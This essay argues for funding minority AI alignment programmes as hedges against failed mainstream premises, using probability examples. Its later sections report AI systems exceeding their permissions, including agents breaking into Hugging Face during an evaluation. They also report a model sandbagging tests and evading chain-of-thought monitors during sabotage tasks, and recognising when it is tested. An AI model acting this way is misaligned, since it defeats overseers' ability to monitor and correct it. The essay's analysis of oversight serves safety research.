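# Funding minority alignment research programmes as hedges against the failure of mainstream assumptions

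## The funding question and the research it concerns

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and keeping them that way as they grow more capable. Most alignment researchers work on existing systems. They train a model, test it, monitor it in use and correct what goes wrong, and they expect improved versions of these methods to work on much more capable systems. This is mainstream alignment research. A much smaller group doubts that the methods will carry over, or wants an alternative ready in case they don't. These researchers approach the problem through mathematics, philosophy or formal proof, and most of the field does not share their starting assumptions. Each such line of work is a minority programme.

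Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend over two years. She could add it to a mainstream line of research, such as tests that catch language models behaving deceptively, where many engineers already work and two years should bring visible progress. Or she could give some of it to a small group of theorists who study what it means for a machine to have goals. Most experts would probably say the theorists are less likely to produce anything useful, and the funder may well agree. If she considers only which project is more likely to succeed, she will choose the tests. The case for the theorists depends on what useful work would remain if the assumption behind the tests turned out to be false. A programme funded mainly for what it would deliver in that event is a hedge.

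Evidence on how experts rank the two options is thin. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, and 53 researchers rated at least one area. They used a five-point scale to score importance (whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances). An area's "promise" score was the product of its two averages. Six of the top ten areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the top area concerned forecasting what models will be able to do. O'Brien and colleagues describe the pattern as a strong focus on practical evaluation and monitoring over theoretical work.

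The winning area's score rests on just three ratings of importance and four of tractability, and the survey encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. The two-year frame also counts against work that might matter a great deal but could not yield a usable result that soon, as the survey's discussion acknowledges. A bigger gap for a funder considering hedges is that respondents rated each area separately, without having to say how much it would be worth if the areas ranked above it failed.

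### What most of the field does

The main lines of mainstream work overlap a good deal, and developers often use several at once.

- Iterative training on feedback: people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. In a common variant another AI does the rating, following a written list of principles.
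- Scalable oversight tries to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the bet that truth is easier to defend than falsehood.
- Interpretability looks inside a neural network for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Researchers can then read those patterns or alter them.
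- Monitoring means that a person or a second system watches what a model does in use, including any reasoning it writes out, and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. A neighbouring line called control assumes that the model may be working against its overseers and asks how to get useful work out of it anyway.
- Automated alignment research hands much of the research itself to AI systems, under some degree of human supervision. The hope is that each generation can help to align the next.

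People who work this way may still worry about the results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post presented as one researcher's intuitions, gives a fair idea of their outlook. It holds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their intended behaviour. But it also holds that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes, and that adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave) remains unsolved. A funder who accepts this picture has an obvious use for her $10 million, which is to speed up the improvement already under way.

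### What the minority programmes attempt

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what goals, reasoning and decision-making are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Its researchers hope to learn which properties any aligned system must have, whatever it runs on, and eventually to design systems that keep those properties when they modify themselves.

Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI seek a proof or quantified bound showing that an AI system meets a safety specification, relative to a stated model of the world. In one version, a gatekeeper sits between a possibly dangerous system and its users and passes on only the actions it can show to be safe.

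The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads another minority programme, Scientist AI, which aims to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. In a separate programme, the researcher Steve Byrnes studies the brain circuitry behind human social instincts, hoping that engineers could adapt some of it for AI.

Pessimism about alignment is found in mainstream work as well as minority programmes, so the field doesn't divide into optimists who do mainstream work and pessimists who do the rest. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of who is working on what, labels many research agendas by how hard a version of the alignment problem they target. It gives the label "worst-case" to guaranteed safe AI, but also to control and debate, which are both mainstream.

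It is better to divide research programmes by their premises, meaning the claims about AI or its development that must be true for their results to help. Arb Research sketches a long list of premises behind iterative training, including that progress is generally smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive their trainers at the first attempt. Control research drops the assumption that the model is on our side, but it still needs overseers who can catch a hostile model's sabotage.

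### How people are spread across the field

The same review estimates how many people work on each agenda, in full-time equivalents (one person working full time counts as one). The table shows some of these estimates.

| Line of work | What it involves | Estimate by Arb Research |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting models by optimising their output | Over 500 "in some sense" |
| Capability evaluations | Testing what models can do | 100+ |
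| Red-teaming | Attacking models to expose failures | 100+ |
| Monitoring concepts | Reading concepts from a model's internal activity | 50–100 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Proofs or bounds relative to a world model | 10–100 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of goals, reasoning and decisions | No figure |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Tiling agents | How an agent can modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 |
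| Natural abstractions | How concepts form and translate between minds | 1–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations that predict extreme behaviour | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents, human and artificial | 3 |

The missing figure for agent foundations matters because agent foundations is the best-known theoretical programme. Its entry names eight researchers, but the list can't be treated as a headcount, since the entry for iterative alignment after the initial training phase names only four, and surely more people than that work on it. The review's eight other theory entries do carry estimates, which total 14 to 73 people, or 24 to 173 with guaranteed safe AI included. Iterative alignment alone is estimated at 500 or more. If the number is 500, the ratio of the combined total to iterative alignment is between roughly one to three and one to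 twenty, and it is lower if more than 500 people work on iterative alignment.

These counts are useful for little more than orders of magnitude. Arb Research says that its reviewers are not specialists in most of the agendas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Several of the ranges span a factor of ten. Adding entries together may also count some people twice, because the same person can appear under more than one heading. The theorist Abram Demski, for example, is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio reported that the titles of all three papers in the company's entry did not exist, although the links led to real work. That error concerns titles rather than headcounts, but it suggests that the entries were not checked closely.

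The estimates are also ageing. They cover the year to 30 November 2025, and by the review's estimate the field is growing by around 20% a year. If the review stays annual, the period covered by a 2026 edition would not end before the end of November 2026.

The 500 people counted "in some sense" are mostly on teams at AI companies that refine models after initial training, and much of their work makes the product better. This matters more to a funder than the exact total. Dung and Mai (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that training on human feedback improves helpfulness and reduces behaviour, such as insults, that companies want to avoid anyway. Companies therefore have their own reasons to pay for this research, and Arb Research lists "most of the industry" as its funder. Nobody sells a product that depends on a theory of self-modifying agents. A grant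 to iterative alignment therefore adds to a large amount of commercial money, while a grant to a theory group may decide whether the group exists. This doesn't show that the theory is worth having, but it does mean that a funder learns little about what her own money would change by comparing the average quality of the two fields.

### The argument for hedging

Victoria Krakovna argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) that safety funders should spread money across research based on different assumptions.

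1. Mainstream alignment research needs certain premises to be true, and some of them may be false.
2. If one of those premises is false, many mainstream methods fail together, including the ones that extra money would have paid for.
3. At least one minority programme does not need that premise.
4. With the money on offer, that programme has a real chance of producing a usable result.
5. The result would reach AI developers in time, and they would use it.
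6. The gain in the overall chance of success is larger than the gain from spending the same money on the mainstream.

The funder should give the minority programme some of the money, even though it looks less likely to succeed when she judges it on its own.

If steps 3, 4 and 5 each hold with only modest probability, the chance that all three hold may be small, and step 6 must still be true when it is. The conclusion also covers only "some of the money". The argument does not imply that minority programmes deserve more than the mainstream, and a funder can accept it without thinking the mainstream will fail.

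Dung and Mai give the clearest support for step 2. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, disaster occurs once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, it occurs one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques and find that the cheapest and most widely usable ones (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones) share almost all their failure conditions, because all three rely on the same standard way of building a model. They call the analysis exploratory, and the table behind it records their own judgements rather than experimental results. They recommend that research often favour a technique whose failures are less correlated with the rest, even if it fails more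 often. They also see value in keeping methods in reserve so that if AI systems began to resist shutdown, for instance, developers would already have another way to train them.

Some funders already reason along these lines. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, a ten-week training programme for alignment researchers, explained why he made a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which helps academics from outside computer science to develop new approaches to AI safety. Kidd thought that some of the basic research it supports had a low chance of succeeding but could be critical if his expectations were wrong, for example if the first AI systems meant to help with alignment did not work, if AI capabilities increased abruptly, or if there was more time than he thought. He considered the MATS mix of basic and applied research the better strategy overall, but funded PIBBSS because MATS and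 the AI companies already covered the rest. He admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research, and he gave the minimum the project had asked for. Few funders can make the judgement that step 4 requires by themselves, and the experts they could consult are often the people asking for the money.

Two objections come up more than any others. One is that the hedges produce little, which challenges step 4. Some of the evidence comes from people who like this kind of work. In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann, who co-founded the organisation and led it until shortly before the grant, wrote that she was not entirely happy with its concrete research output after its first two years. She had seen many appealing theoretical threads come to nothing because no feedback from real systems guided them. She proposed keeping the theory but connecting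 it to experiments sooner. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that history supports this, since he found it hard to picture Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as dependent on quick feedback from the systems of their day. PIBBSS replied that Carnot and Shannon surely did benefit from the industry around them. The exchange did not settle the question, and a handful of famous successes could not settle it, because the theorists who failed are mostly unknown and can't be compared with them.

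The other objection, which challenges step 3, is that the hedges rest on assumptions that the mainstream also needs. For example, a guaranteed-safe scheme might have AI systems write most of the specification and the model of the world, because people could never write them fast enough. A computer can check the proof, but someone still has to trust that the specification is right and that the model leaves nothing important out. If the AI systems that wrote them were already deceiving their overseers, the scheme could fail for the same reason as the mainstream methods it was supposed to replace.

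## Working out what a hedge adds

Step 6 of the argument compares the gain from funding a hedge with the gain from spending the same money on mainstream research. A funder can estimate both with a short calculation, and the hedge's gain can be larger even if she is not risk-averse.

Suppose a funder is risk-neutral, meaning that she judges a gamble only by its average result, and she wants the best possible chance that somebody finds a way to make powerful AI safe. She shouldn't simply rank projects by their chance of success and fund them from the top, because once developers have one method that keeps powerful AI safe, another that does the same job is worth far less. That ranking would be about right in much of charity, where successes add up. Two vaccination campaigns, for example, protect roughly twice as many people as one.

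*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two teams working on one problem, where society benefits only from the better result. Although the model assumes that society is risk-neutral, society gains when the teams' outcomes become less correlated, provided that each team's own prospects stay the same. The average benefit rises because there are fewer cases in which both teams succeed and one success is wasted, and therefore fewer in which both fail. For an investor with two shares, lower correlation only makes the total steadier, since she collects the return on both.

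### The formula and a running example

A hedge therefore raises the overall chance of success only in the cases where the mainstream has failed:

marginal value = P(mainstream fails) × P(hedge delivers, given that the mainstream fails)

P stands for probability. The last term can be higher or lower than the hedge's stand-alone value, which is its chance of delivering across all cases.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose mainstream alignment research, at its current funding, has a 60% chance of producing methods that keep powerful AI safe. The funder can spend her $10 million on the deception tests or on the theory group, and neither project will happen without her. Either project, if it succeeded, would be enough by itself to keep powerful AI safe.

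The theory group has a 10% chance of delivering, and for now that chance is the same whether or not the mainstream succeeds. The mainstream fails 40% of the time, so the theory group adds 40% × 10%, or 4 percentage points. The tests have a 30% chance of delivering, so they look much better when she judges them alone. But they depend on nearly everything the rest of the mainstream depends on, and they would deliver in only 1% of the cases where the rest fails, so they add 40% × 1%, or 0.4 points.

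| Project | Stand-alone value | Part that overlaps with mainstream success | Marginal value | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | – | 60% |
| Deception tests | 30% | 29.6 points | 0.4 points | 60.4% |
| Theory group | 10% | 6 points | 4 points | 64% |

The philosopher Philip Kitcher reached the same sum by another route in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography gives each of them a better chance than guesswork with toy models. Each chemist sensibly chooses crystallography, and the problem remains unsolved because only the models would have solved it. Kitcher calculates the community's chance of success with both methods by adding their separate chances and subtracting the chance that both succeed. For the theory group, that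 gives 60 + 10 − 6, which is again 64.

The comparison depends almost entirely on the 1% figure. If the deception tests were fully independent of the rest of the mainstream, they would deliver in 30% of the cases where it fails and add 12 points, three times as much as the theory group. The two projects add the same amount if the tests deliver in 10% of those cases, so a funder who can defend a figure of 15% should pay for the tests, even though they belong to the mainstream. Dung and Mai judged that several standard techniques share nearly all their failure conditions, which is a reason to expect a low figure, but they didn't say how low.

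The theory group's figure is just as open to question. The group's marginal value could be anything from zero, if it succeeds only when the mainstream does too, to the full 10 points, if it succeeds only when the mainstream fails. The second case can arise because, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out, a problem in basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance, so one project's success implies another's failure.

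To estimate the figure, the funder can imagine learning that the mainstream has failed and ask how hopeful she would then be about the theorists. She might be less hopeful than before, since the failure would be some evidence that alignment is very hard or that a premise both programmes need is false. The 10% should also exclude results that would come too late or that developers would ignore.

In an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna applied a looser test to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for theoretical work. She considered its research somewhat controversial but useful, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. A funder who uses the formula also has to consider whether the group would succeed in the cases where the mainstream fails, since unusual assumptions add nothing if it wouldn't.

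### How the answer depends on confidence in the mainstream

People who agree on the theory group's chance of success can still disagree widely about its value if they disagree on how likely the mainstream is to fail. The next table keeps the group's chance at 10% and varies only the chance that the mainstream fails.

| Chance that the mainstream fails | Overall chance without the hedge | Added by the hedge | Overall chance with the hedge |
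|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1 point | 91% |
| 40% | 60% | 4 points | 64% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 points | 19% |

In every row the theory group removes a tenth of the failures, so it adds little for an optimist, who expects few failures. For a pessimist who expects the mainstream to fail nine times in ten, the theory group nearly doubles the overall chance of success and is as likely to succeed as the whole of the mainstream. If she puts the chance of mainstream failure at 95%, theory is more likely to succeed than the mainstream. She would then call theory the main bet, while an optimist could call the same work a hedge. She might also support some mainstream work as a hedge against being wrong.

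*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for variety. It was written when the AI company Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research were still new, and it describes the approaches of such groups as correlated, partly because they all relate to the machine learning methods of the time. It predicts that a world that survives advanced AI would have had far more uncorrelated approaches. The post says explicitly that the correlated approaches might still work, but objects that the field would have little left if they didn't.

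The last row of the table probably overstates what the hedge adds. A person who expects the mainstream to fail nine times in ten usually thinks alignment is a very hard problem, which would make it hard for theorists too. If she gives the theory group only a 2% chance of succeeding when the mainstream fails, the hedge adds 1.8 points, less than half of what the moderate in the middle row expects from it. Pessimism about the mainstream makes a hedge more valuable only if the reasons for that pessimism don't apply equally to the hedge.

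### When being different is not enough

If a minority programme has both a lower stand-alone value and a lower marginal value than a mainstream one of the same cost, a risk-neutral funder has no reason to choose it. Variety has no value of its own in the formula. A theory group that delivers in 1% of the cases where the mainstream fails adds 0.4 points, however unusual its ideas are. Another line of work that adds 2 points is a better use of the money. Dasgupta and Maskin also assume that more unusual research strategies cost more, so in their model the best pair of projects may not be the most different pair possible.

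Philosophers of science have had trouble showing that variety helps in general. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that deliberately looking for novel approaches need not be the best way to search, and that a 2009 model by Weisberg and Muldoon had not established the benefit they claimed for dividing scientists among different search strategies. Kitcher's subtraction still holds, since it follows from the definition of probability. But a funder can't cite the general literature on diversity as proof that a particular unusual programme is worth having.

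There is some reason to expect too few hedges in a field where teams choose their own projects. A team that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that one will succeed where the other fails. Society gains from this, but in Dasgupta and Maskin's model the team ignores the part of the gain that goes to its rival, so competing teams don't vary their projects enough. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics in general work on projects that are "far too similar".

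Kitcher is a little more hopeful about competition. In his model, scientists who want a prize sometimes spread out on their own, because fewer people share the credit for a neglected method. As a community, they can do better than scientists who each pick the most promising method. But Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. An alignment theorist may wait many years before anyone can tell whether her theory was right, so the hope of a prize gives her less reason to choose a neglected method. A funder might therefore reasonably look harder for good work in neglected areas, though she would still have to estimate its value.

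### Other reasons to spread money around

The formula doesn't depend on risk aversion, though funders sometimes defend hedges by comparing them to the choices of a cautious investor, who accepts a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. Risk aversion would make no difference in the running example, because there are only two outcomes, a world with a working solution and a world without one, and anyone who prefers the first should choose whatever makes it most likely. Risk aversion matters when results come in degrees. For example, a funder might accept a lower chance of complete success to make some partial progress nearly certain.

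A separate reason to fund a hedge is the value of information. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), by the economist Richard Nelson, examined when the US Air Force should develop several competing designs side by side. Nelson found the case for doing so clearest when the technical advance sought is large, when there is considerable uncertainty about which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system. Early work on each design then helps the buyer decide which one to finish.

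An alignment funder could use a small grant in the same way. Suppose her best alternative would add 5 points, so the theory group, at 4, isn't worth the full $10 million. A cheap pilot project would show whether the group's chance of delivering when the mainstream fails is 20% or zero, which she considers equally likely. If it is 20%, full funding adds 8 points, 3 more than the alternative. If it is zero, she funds the alternative and has lost only the cost of the pilot. On average, the pilot adds 1.5 points before its cost is subtracted. But it is worth nothing if no result could change her decision, whereas a hedge can help even if she learns nothing along the way. Testing theory is also harder than testing aircraft, because a year of theoretical work may not produce anything like a prototype.

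Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defended another kind of diversification in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts, values or how to reason under uncertainty, that favour a certain kind of giving. He estimated that campaigns against cages could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. Such campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best malaria charities if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but no good if hens don't suffer in a way that matters morally. Karnofsky responded by putting significant money behind each worldview he found highly plausible.

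His argument doesn't need risk aversion either. A charity that achieves nothing does not go bankrupt as an investor might, so he was willing to risk failing completely. He relied partly on diminishing returns, with a rough guess that ten times the money in one area would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the first unit of money does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 in each of the others. On his guess, putting ten units of money into the best one does 10 units of good, while putting one into each does 14. He also argued from fairness that if people with different values had to agree on a rule before knowing which of them would be rich, they might well agree that the rich one should support the others' causes up to a point.

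The fairness argument has little to do with a choice between deception tests and a theory group, because the people behind the two projects mostly want the same thing, to avoid a disaster caused by AI, and disagree about what would work. Diminishing returns apply to both kinds of choice, but Karnofsky didn't recommend his approach to an individual giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. By contrast, the calculation for a hedge can favour the theory group for small donors as well as large ones, provided that the grant is large enough to make a difference to the group's work.

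### Whether concentrating the money would do more good

That proviso leads to a serious objection. A researcher working alone in a new field gets little done, and each of the next few colleagues may add more than the last. Alignment research might also reduce the danger only once it is mature enough to use on a real system. If so, splitting a small field could leave it with several unfinished methods and no usable one. It would then be better to put everybody on the approach that suits the kind of AI most likely to arrive.

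Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a single project is best if increasing returns outweigh the benefit of diversifying. Kitcher worked out when this happens for two patterns of progress. In one, each new worker adds less than the last. A method's chance of success with n workers is then p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as workers are added. A community of N workers should split between two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, where p₁ belongs to the more promising method.

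For example, if the chance of success has a ceiling of 60% for the mainstream and 10% for theory, and everyone starts in the mainstream, it becomes worth moving the first person to theory once the mainstream has reached five-sixths of its ceiling. This figure relies on Kitcher's simplifying assumption that the two methods can't both succeed. If they are independent, as in the running example, some of theory's successes are redundant, and the mainstream should reach about 93% of its ceiling before anyone moves. So even when returns diminish from the start, a much less promising method isn't worth staffing until the better one is close to its ceiling.

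In the other pattern, which fits the objection better, progress is slow at first, speeds up as the group approaches a critical mass, and levels off when the method has all the people it can use. Everyone should then join the more promising method if it can use the whole field. Take a field of 600 people and give both methods the same ceilings as before. If each method could use 1,000 people, the mainstream's chance with all 600 is about 39%. Moving 60 of them to theory would lower that chance by 5 points and add at most 0.1 from theory, so the objection is right in this case. If the mainstream could use only 500 people, the same move would not reduce its chance at all. And if theory needed only 100, those 60 would give it a chance of about 6.5%, which adds 2.6 points after multiplying by the 40% chance that the mainstream fails.

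Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. Arb Research's headcount for iterative alignment suggests that this part of the mainstream is well past the early stage when few people worked on it. Karnofsky's guess about tenfold spending also covered causes such as the risks of advanced AI, but it was an intuition from 2016, when the field was much smaller. Neither figure shows how many people the mainstream could use before adding more stopped helping. Some mainstream areas are also small, and the argument for concentration may still hold for them.

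The objection also applies to the hedges, many of which have fewer than ten researchers. On Kitcher's second curve, a programme with a tenth of the people it could use has reached less than 3% of its ceiling. Doubling its staff takes it to about 10%, so a funder may do better to support one hedge properly than to give two just enough to survive. Kitcher saw a similar problem for a scientist thinking of leaving the popular method, since one person can't make a neglected method productive. His remedy was for a laboratory director to change direction and take the whole laboratory along. A funder can do something like this by paying for a group instead of a single theorist.

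She may not have to take those people from the mainstream, either. Kitcher treats scientists as interchangeable and acknowledges that this leaves out differences in talent and interest. A good interpretability researcher might make a poor decision theorist, and moving that researcher would hurt both fields. A grant that attracts a mathematician who would never have worked on language models takes only money from the mainstream.

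## Listing the mainstream premises that could fail

In the running example, mainstream research has a 40% chance of failing. How much a hedge would help depends on why it fails. If developers have stopped building systems like today's, a theory that applies to any kind of agent may still be useful. If people can't check what a much more capable system tells them, the theory helps only if it gives them something they can check. So the funder needs a list of the premises behind mainstream research and some idea of how likely each one is to be false.

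### Finding the premises in published plans

Some developers state their assumptions openly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan is based on five core assumptions about how AI will develop.

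| Assumption | What DeepMind does because of it |
|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: progress still comes from more computing power and data, used for learning and search | Concentrates on methods that fit today's training process |
| No human ceiling: AI does not stop improving at human level | Uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems |
| Uncertain timelines: powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Prefers safety measures that it could apply at short notice |
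| Possible acceleration: AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress | Expects to give AI more of the safety work |
| Approximate continuity: abilities do not leap ahead of computing power and research effort | Tests and corrects its methods as models improve |

Some of these assumptions are only precautions. The funder can identify the real premises by supposing each assumption false in turn and asking whether the plan would still work. If AI stopped improving at human level, DeepMind would have prepared for a problem that never arose, but its safeguards would be no worse. The same is true if powerful AI takes decades or if progress never accelerates.

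DeepMind's plan depends on progress being continuous, because a sudden leap would leave no time to test and correct anything. Its dependence on the current paradigm is more complicated. Shah and colleagues argue that if progress within the paradigm stalls, much of their research becomes irrelevant, but much of the danger also goes away. If a new paradigm replaces it, many of their plans no longer apply and DeepMind would need to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. They add that agent foundations and formal methods are worth some investment as longer-term bets, so they see a place for hedges even though their own plan is mainstream.

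A plan also contains premises not listed as assumptions. When a question is too hard for people to judge, DeepMind wants to break it into easier ones that researchers "hypothesize can be supervised". The method fails if that hypothesis is wrong. The problems a plan postpones are also worth reading. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk that a model's goals might drift as it reasons and learns during use, partly because the models of the time seemed much worse than people at learning new skills on the spot. A funder should recheck that judgement with every new generation of models.

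Arb Research gives a longer and more technical list for iterative alignment. It includes the assumptions that models learn broadly human-like concepts, that training does not produce an inner optimiser with a goal of its own, and that rewarding wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. These are different reasons for expecting a model that behaves well in training to behave well elsewhere, so a funder can treat them as one premise. Reducing both lists in this way leaves five:

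1. Future systems will resemble current ones in the ways that safety methods depend on.
2. Capability will grow gradually enough for developers to notice errors and fix them.
3. Good behaviour under test will carry over to situations that nobody can test.
4. People with AI help can judge work that is beyond their own ability.
5. People can trust AI systems to do much of the alignment research.

Few mainstream methods need all five. Control, for example, can do without the third.

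### Future systems resemble current ones

Suppose a developer got better results from a quite different design that relied little on training on large amounts of data. Training on human or AI feedback might not suit the new system. The system might contain nothing that interpretability tools built for today's neural networks could read, and it might produce no written reasoning that monitors could follow. Researchers would then lose all of these methods at about the same time.

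Shah and colleagues think such a change is unlikely in the near future because the current approach has a large head start in expertise and investment, its continuing success gives companies little reason to fund alternatives, and no mature rival shows similar promise. Their detailed argument covers only the period to 2030. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered support for this view in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that AI continues to become more intelligent as developers use larger computers, and he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

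But a safety method can stop working without any change of paradigm. One important method is monitoring a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra belongs to the current paradigm on any reasonable definition, and according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused the decline. A funder should therefore ask whether future systems will keep the particular property that each method depends on, which is a more demanding condition than the one DeepMind defends.

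### Capability grows gradually enough to correct errors

This premise fails if a new model can reliably do many things its predecessor could not, including getting around safeguards designed for that predecessor. The researcher Nate Soares describes a "sharp left turn", in which a system's capabilities suddenly extend to many new areas, its alignment does not extend equally well, and many of its existing alignment properties break. Iterative training, capability tests and staged release would fail together, because all three depend on developers surviving their mistakes and learning from them.

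Shah and colleagues at DeepMind can accept some surprises in AI progress, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. They cite research in which average scores on broad tests were predictable to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold, and a historical survey in which sudden leaps in technology were rare. But an error of 20 points is quite large for predicting whether a model can escape from a test environment.

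A more serious weakness is that DeepMind measures continuity against computing power and research effort rather than calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, a year's worth of ordinary progress might take a month. Each step could be gradual, but human safety researchers would have only a month to respond. DeepMind proposes having AI do more of the safety work as well. When progress accelerates, this premise therefore depends on the premise that AI is trustworthy enough to do alignment research, and both could easily fail together. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development.

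There is also recent evidence that developers can still correct errors as they appear. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Drawing on the incident, OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and that Astra did so in 0%. This is how mainstream researchers hope the process will work, but a model could pass the test and still behave badly in other situations.

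### Good behaviour carries over from tests to untestable situations

No test can fully reproduce a powerful system's first real opportunity to escape human control, so developers have to infer from easier cases how it would behave. If the inference is wrong, behavioural tests, red-teaming and training on feedback could all give reassuring but mistaken results. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to show that training has covered enough of the situations a model might meet.

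Pachocki calls this the fundamental challenge of alignment, and says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise. He describes weaknesses in both main kinds of alignment training. One rewards a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. The other shapes the model's character through the data it learns from. Later training on very hard tasks can weaken the effect, because the model may learn to bend its principles to reach the goal.

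The best experimental support for the premise comes from an Anthropic study published in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, bias, invented facts and agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, they set five AI agents to work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

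share of gap closed = (score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left one test unimproved. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities.

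Each failure also had one test that the agents never saw. On these hidden tests, the top-ranked methods improved on the original model for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations run by an auditing tool. However, when agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Good behaviour can therefore generalise beyond the tests used to produce it, at least if those tests are varied enough.

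It is much less clear how far it can spread. The hidden tests measured the same known failures in other ways, and the small models in the main experiment had at most seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, which is where Pachocki expects trouble.

A more capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, an evaluation group quoted by the AI news outlet Transformer, did not regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, because Astra showed more awareness of being tested. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. None of this shows that Astra is hiding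 bad intentions, but a funder should give its 0% score less weight than the same score from a model that could not tell a test from real use.

### People with AI help can judge work beyond their own ability

DeepMind pursues scalable oversight, including a form of debate, under the name "amplified oversight". The ideal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood every reason behind the system's output and had unlimited time to think about it. Shah and colleagues expect people to be able to oversee a moderately stronger system, though perhaps not a superintelligent one. They also warn that people may be systematically biased even about the simple questions that hard ones are broken into.

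If this premise failed, judges would approve flawed work because they couldn't see what was wrong with it, and their AI helpers would either miss the flaw too or notice it without reporting it. Training would then reward convincing answers even when they were wrong. Debate, training on feedback and the most careful level of monitoring would all be weakened, because they depend on these judgements.

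Overseers can judge work more easily when they can see the reasoning behind it, so the decline in monitorability makes oversight harder. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the chain of thought itself, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, but writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes: models increasingly mix their reasoning with communication that developers do have to supervise, are getting better at controlling their reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. All three seem likely to grow as models become more capable.

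OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The Stack reports that the UK's AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions about Astra's reasoning. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said there was currently no good substitute for this kind of monitoring.

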